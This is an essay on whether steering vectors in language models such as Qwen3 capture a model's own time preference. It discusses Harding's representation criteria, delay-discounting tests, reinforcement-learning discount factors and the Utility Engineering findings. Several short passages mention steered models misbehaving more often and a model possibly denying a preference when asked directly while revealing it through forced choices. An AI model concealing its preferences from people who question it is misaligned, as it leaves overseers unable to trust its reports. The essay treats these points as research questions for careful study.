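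The model may also be recalling an economics textbook. Many of the models Cook and colleagues tested immediately identified the job search as a standard economics problem, so the researchers presented the same mathematics as a decision about selling an asset. The estimated β was 0.46 higher for the job search than for the asset sale in Mistral Small 3.1 and 0.38 lower in Phi 4, which are large differences for a number between 0 and 1. Cook and colleagues suggest prior knowledge as one possible explanation. Well-known tests such as the Kirby questionnaire could have the same problem, so new scenarios with the same amounts and delays would be useful.

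### Tests that separate the explanations

Delayed losses are especially useful because they reverse the expected choice. Suppose someone must pay 100 dollars now or 150 dollars in a year. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 0.01 per day, the later payment feels like a loss of 32 dollars today, so the person waits. With k = 0.0005, it feels like a loss of 127 dollars, so the person pays now.

Steering toward patience should make a model choose the later option more often for gains and less often for losses. A vector that favors later dates or larger numbers would increase later choices in both cases. Testing with delayed losses doesn't rule out risk, though, because if steering made the model assign a higher probability to future payments happening, it would also choose to wait for gains and pay debts early more often.

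| Check | What time preference predicts | What would count against it | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries without delay, such as a sure 45 dollars or a 50% chance of 100, both today | The sure amount equal in value to the gamble hardly changes | It changes about as much as the premium for waiting | Only in reverse: Leng and Nguyen steered risk and measured delay choices |
| Delays with guaranteed payment, in a model that responds to stated risk | Steering still changes the premium, especially for long waits | The effect mostly disappears when payment is certain | No published steering test found |
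| Delayed losses, such as paying 100 dollars now or 150 in a year | Steering toward patience makes the model pay now more often | It makes the model choose the later payment more often, as it does for gains | No published steering test found |
| Health or effort in place of money, such as 10 days without pain now or 15 in a year | Choices shift in the same direction as for money, though perhaps by a different amount | Only choices about money shift | Partly: Mráz and Shenk steered written plans, but these don't measure how a larger benefit offsets a longer delay |
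| General ability, including arithmetic, facts and comparing durations | Accuracy stays the same at strengths that change patience | Errors increase along with the change in patience, or the model misjudges durations | Partly: Panickssery and colleagues found little change in general knowledge, while Mráz and Shenk found changes in travel planning |

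## When a direction may be called the model's own value for waiting

Making a model more patient by steering does not by itself show that researchers have found the model's own value for waiting. The table breaks that conclusion into separate claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Why the claim above it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The activations carry information about delay | A probe predicts the delay on new prompts in which amount and wording vary independently | – |
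| Changing the activations along a direction changes choices | Steering moves choices much further than many random vectors of the same length | A probe can read a property that no later layer uses |
| The model normally uses the direction | Copying the value along it between prompts that differ only in delay carries over the effect of the delay | Steering can produce activations that a change in delay never produces |
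| The direction acts as a discount on reward | Its effect grows with the delay and in proportion to the reward | A model can use the delay to check a deadline or to judge risk |
| The preference is the model's own | The same discounting appears whoever receives the reward, and it guides what the model does | The discount may belong to the user whom the model advises or the character it plays |

### Harding's criteria

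Philosophers have long asked when one part of a system represents something. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns conditions that many of them accept into tests for language models. A set of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
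- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A probe that works on new inputs is enough to meet the information criterion. The short-long directions in both Qwen3 studies meet it for whether a written answer is short-term or long-term. Neither study reports a probe that predicts the delay of a payment, so the directions have not yet been shown to meet it for delay.

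*Use and usability* (2026), a review of how different fields understand representation, suggests that readable information may not count as a representation unless other parts of the system can access it. Information in a transformer's residual stream meets this condition almost automatically, because every later layer reads the stream. Researchers still have to show that a later layer uses the information.

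Harding tests whether a model uses information about a property by reducing that information, leaving information about other properties roughly unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Without information about whether the subject is singular or plural, it should give each about 50 per cent. If it instead gave "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the intervention would have changed something else.

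Suppose a model chooses to wait for 150 dollars 95 per cent of the time when the wait is a week and 10 per cent of the time when it is ten years. If the model lost all information about the delay, the two rates should become equal. If they instead fell to 60 and 1 per cent, the log-odds of waiting would have dropped by about 2.5 in both cases, so the model would have become less willing to wait but would still distinguish a week from ten years.

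Steering can't pass this test because it adds the same vector to every prompt. The differences between prompts at that layer don't change, so steering removes no information about delay.

Properties often vary together. Harding accepts that if researchers cannot change the information about one property without changing the information about another, there may be no fact about which of the two the activations represent. This may apply to the direction that Mráz and Shenk steer along, because it could also encode urgency or abstraction.

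### Can a preference be wrong?

Misrepresentation matters because it can explain a system's mistakes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a small network that has to judge whether inputs are the same. When part of the network encodes two different inputs as the same, that error helps explain the network's wrong answer.

A model's representation of a delay can be wrong in this sense, because the prompt gives the actual delay. If the delay in the prompt is ten years but the activation has the value that normally goes with ten weeks, the model has misrepresented the delay. Harding's test is to correct the activation and see whether the answer improves.

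Deadlines suit this test well because some answers are clearly wrong. With a deadline of one to five years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses a payment that arrives too late about half the time. Researchers could decode the deadline from the activations on those prompts. If the decoded deadline is wrong and correcting it in the activations fixes the choice, the model misrepresented the deadline. If the decoded deadline is right, the model has the information but fails to use it. The second explanation seems more likely because the model's choices on these prompts follow the order of the options. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe a gap between rich internal representation and weak influence on behavior.

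What counts as a mistake is much less clear for a discount. The prompt gives the delay but not what 150 dollars in a year should be worth today. Researchers could treat a choice as a mistake when it departs from the model's usual choices, or when it departs from what the user wants, but the same choice could be a mistake by one standard and correct by the other.

Some philosophers would drop the misrepresentation criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and so need not be part of the test. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting explanations less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the criterion redundant for beliefs and proposes four others: accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity.

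Uniformity across domains seems to be an especially useful test for time preference. If a direction affected choices about dollars but not about health or effort, calling it the model's value for waiting would be misleading.

Harding's account covers only how parts of a system represent properties of its inputs, not what the system as a whole believes or wants. A direction could therefore meet all three criteria for delay even if the model had no preference about waiting.

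### From delay to discount

Because a discount multiplies the reward, it makes predictions that other uses of delay do not.

If steering changes a model's discount, its effect should scale with the amount. Suppose a model chooses a later payment over 100 dollars now only if the payment is at least 150 dollars, and steering raises that minimum to 300. When the immediate sum is 1,000 dollars, the minimum should rise from 1,500 to 3,000 if steering changed a discount, but only to 1,650 if it made the model add a flat 150 dollars for the inconvenience. People tend to discount small sums more steeply than large ones, so the scaling need not be exact, but the two predictions are far enough apart to distinguish.

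Mráz and Shenk already have the data for this comparison. Their immediate offers range from $30 to $800, but they report only multipliers that combine all the amounts. Separate multipliers for small and large offers would show whether the effect scales with the amount.

Discounting also predicts that steering will hardly matter when the wait is very short. A large effect on choices with a one-hour wait would instead suggest a general dislike of delayed offers.

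### Does choosing require a stored value?

A model's choices could fit a discount formula perfectly even if the model did not compute what each offer is worth. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain computes such values.

Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, scanned people as they chose between 20 dollars immediately and larger sums later. They used each person's choices to estimate how much that person valued the delayed offers. Activity in several brain regions, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, tracked this value, and the activity fell more steeply with delay in more impatient people.

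*The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) proposes that the brain does not normally choose by representing value on a common scale. People and animals could instead learn directly which action to take, or follow simple rules. Brain activity that correlates with value might then reflect something else that varies with value.

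The hyperbolic formula shows how this could work. Someone who discounts hyperbolically waits for a later sum L instead of taking S now if:

L / (1 + kD) > S

Rearranging the inequality gives:

L/S − 1 > kD

The second version compares the premium with k times the delay, D. For a choice between 100 dollars now and 150 in a year, with k = 0.001 per day, the premium is 0.5 and kD is 0.365, so the chooser waits. The choices always match those of someone who computes discounted values, but this calculation never produces the discounted value of the delayed offer. A regression could still predict that value from the premium, the immediate sum and the delay, and a researcher might mistake the prediction for a stored value.

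One reply is that such shortcuts are narrow. This one works only if one option is immediate, whereas a common scale can rank any mixture of money, health and free time. Ranking 100 options takes 100 values on a common scale but up to 4,950 direct comparisons. Storing values is therefore efficient, but that doesn't prove the model does it, because a learned rule can also extend to new cases.

Language models allow a more direct reply, because information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the prompt states the delayed offer first, the activations at the end of that offer cannot reflect a comparison with an immediate offer that comes later. Researchers could find a direction at that point using offers that differ only in amount, then copy the activations' component along it between offers that differ only in delay. This should change the model's choice as changing the delay would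 if the model has already combined amount and delay into a single value, but should have very little effect if it stores them separately. A failed test would not rule out stored values, since the model might compute them only after it has seen both offers.

This dispute affects how to read the patching results. Rios-Sialer and colleagues cite human studies as evidence that temporal preference has a location in the brain, predicts behavior, responds to intervention and is internally organized. They then look for the same features in a language model. But a network that has learned only a rule for choosing could have all four features without storing the value of any offer.

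### Advice, roles and the model's own preference

Suppose that experiments did establish a discount. It would still be unclear whose discount it was.

In Mráz and Shenk's money questions for Qwen3-32B, a user has an offer and asks what to choose. In the investment prompts of Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the model plays the head of a household. The model does not receive the money or have to wait for it in either case. A financial adviser can tell clients to wait and still spend her own salary on payday, so her advice is poor evidence of her own patience.

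The extra money that Qwen3-32B required without steering could reflect the usual advice in its training data, an estimate of what the user wants, or a tendency present in all the model's choices. Steering could act on any of these three.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by changing what the prompt says about the user. If adding that she hates waiting moves the activation toward the short-term end, the direction at least partly tracks the user's patience. Researchers could also ask the model to predict what a stranger would choose. If steering changed that prediction as much as it changed the advice, steering would have altered the model's general representation of how people value time.

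Cook and colleagues found that point of view also matters in other economic choices. Switching from the first to the third person systematically changed how models divided a sum of money. They use "preferences" to mean patterns in a model's choices and state that language models do not want anything. In this sense, Qwen3-32B has a time preference, as long as the description includes the task used to measure it.

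Research on emotion in language models makes a similar distinction. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues identified representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that steering these representations changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. The paper treats this as evidence about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. On this reading, a concept of fear can affect the model's behavior even if the model feels nothing.

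The same research found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. The directions for the current speaker overlap with those the researchers extracted from third-person stories. A direction for patience could likewise apply to the model's current role, the user or a character in a story. Comparing its activation in all three settings would show how general it is, but a direction that responded equally to anyone's patience would not identify the model's own preference.

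### The discount factor in training

Reinforcement learning also uses a discount factor, which is easy to confuse with time preference. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions or answers, receives numerical scores called rewards, and adjusts its weights to earn higher ones. The training algorithm adds up rewards as follows:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is the discount factor, usually between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. For a language model, a step is typically a token or an action rather than a day.

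Suppose human raters give high scores to answers that recommend waiting a year for 150 dollars over taking a smaller sum now. The model receives the score when it finishes the answer, not a year later, so training will favor patient advice even with a low discount factor γ, provided the patient and impatient answers are about equally long. If the raters preferred advice to take the smaller sum, training with γ = 1 would produce impatient advice. The discount factor doesn't determine the preference a model expresses in text, and researchers can't infer the discount factor from that preference.

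The discount factor can still affect behavior. With γ = 0.99, a score at the end of a 10-token answer keeps 90 per cent of its value, but after 100 tokens it keeps only 37 per cent. Training would then favor short answers. A model could have this kind of impatience about tokens and still recommend 50-year investments.

In longer tasks, γ could influence whether a system stops early with a modest result or keeps working toward a better one, but researchers would have to observe such tasks directly to find out. Mráz and Shenk suggest that temporal preferences may contribute to long-term planning and reward-seeking, but changing a model's advice about money does not test whether it seeks rewards of its own.

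### Coherent preferences or unstable answers?

Calling a preference the model's own also assumes that the model has reasonably stable preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that value systems emerge in language models as they get larger. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property.

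The researchers fitted a utility model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the language model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. For example, if the two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the outcome with the higher average about 84 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately in larger models.

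Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z, but z to x. Random choices among three outcomes would form a cycle a quarter of the time, while the largest models' choices did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Linear probes could predict the utilities from activations, and did so more accurately in larger models.

Consistency alone doesn't establish a value, however. A program that always chose the alphabetically first outcome would never produce a cycle in its choices. The probes show only that researchers can read the utilities from the activations. A further experiment with open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, gives better evidence. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time, so the utilities predicted open answers as well as forced choices between A and B.

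The better hyperbolic fit of larger models' choices doesn't on its own imply that these models give considerable weight to the future, although Mazeika and colleagues also take it to imply this. A hyperbolic chooser with a discount rate of k = 1 per day would value 150 dollars in a year at 41 cents today.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether such preferences come from the model or from how it is tested. They studied cultural values in five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often changed answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

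One experiment tested long-term and short-term orientation, a dimension researchers use to compare cultures. Models rated job application letters rewritten in one tone or the other. Asking for reasons before the rating, or changing the model's role between hiring manager, applicant and career coach, affected this dimension more than any of the other five. The experiment did not measure discount rates, but it suggests that studies measuring patience with one prompt and no written reasoning may get results that depend on that setup.

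Khan and colleagues also re-examined the *Utility Engineering* result that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They too found unequal values when the answer scale had no neutral option, but when they added one, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

The neutral answers don't settle whether the preference is real. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model might deny such a preference when asked directly, yet reveal it across many forced choices. GPT-4o may have learned that equality is the acceptable answer, or the forced choices may have made a trivial tendency look like a preference. A test in which the model allocates limited resources, with equal division as an option, would be more informative than another rating scale.

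The evidence on both sides comes from older models, and newer ones may be more stable. Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in particular circumstances and say that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. Cook and colleagues report stable discounting under tightly controlled prompts, but their estimates from the job-search task were fragile. A claim about time preference therefore needs evidence of stability on the task in question, and general evidence that large models are coherent or erratic cannot settle it.

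### Directions that change during a conversation

A direction can also change meaning while the model is running. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly using Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, then applied it after conversations on various topics.

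In one test, the user told the model that it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of its real answers. After a few exchanges, false answers lay on the "true" side of the direction. The probe might have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers added opposite-day prompts to the training data and trained a new probe to separate true answers from false ones with or without the instruction.

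Even this more robust direction reversed in longer conversations. After a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the direction still worked for general science questions but reversed for questions about consciousness. The model's accuracy also fell, from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions and from 86 to 36 per cent on questions about consciousness.

When the model alternated between two sides of an argument, the direction flipped with the role. Stories that were clearly science fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the pattern fits role-play better than a change in what the model believes. In some experiments, steering along a direction had opposite effects at different points in the conversation.

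It is hard to call a short-long direction the model's own if its meaning changes with the role the model plays, because it would then reflect the current character more than any lasting preference. Both Qwen3 studies built their directions from single questions and tested them without a preceding conversation, so they don't show whether this happens. If the model first played an impatient trader, the same direction might no longer separate short-term from long-term answers, or steering towards "long-term" might make the model less patient.

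Lampinen and colleagues tested directions for truth and ethics, not time, on a small set of conversations. The changes were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and slight in the 4-billion-parameter version, so a direction may be more likely to change in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3-14B, but that model was too unreliable on the harder questions for the longer tests. To adapt their method to time preference, researchers could include prompts in which the model argues for the option it would normally reject, then check the direction again after a long conversation.

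### How to word the claim

The evidence so far supports the claim that adding a direction derived from short-term and long-term written answers changes how much extra money Qwen3-32B requires before it advises a user to wait. The claim is specific to that model, intervention and task, and it leaves open what the direction represents.

No experiment has shown that Qwen3 normally uses the direction to store a discount rate, that the direction acts as a discount, or that the preference belongs to the model instead of the user it advises. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that researchers have found the direction in which Qwen3 stores its own discount rate.

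The claim by Rios-Sialer and colleagues that temporal preference is localizable is also worded too broadly. Their patching results show that attention in layers 21 and 24 of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 strongly affects the model's answers to investment questions, most of which state a deadline.

An experiment that could justify the stronger claim would start with money questions that differ only in delay. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, which would help here because Mráz and Shenk describe their choices of layer and strength as exploratory. The researchers would fix the layer, direction and measures beforehand. They would then swap the value along the direction between short-delay and long-delay prompts, and afterward hold it constant while the delay changes. They would also steer along the direction and check that the required sum scales with the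 amount, hardly changes for very short waits, and does not shift because of risk or mood.

If the tests succeed, researchers could say that Qwen3-32B discounts delayed money along this direction when it advises users. To call the discount the model's own, they would have to repeat the tests when the model plays different roles, when it predicts a stranger's choice, and after long conversations. They would also need a task in which the model can stop early with a smaller result or keep working for a larger one. "The model's own value for waiting" would be a reasonable description of its behavior if the same direction and a similar discount rate controlled its decisions to continue, and if both stayed the same when the user's or character's patience changed. This description would apply whether or not the model feels anything about the wait.
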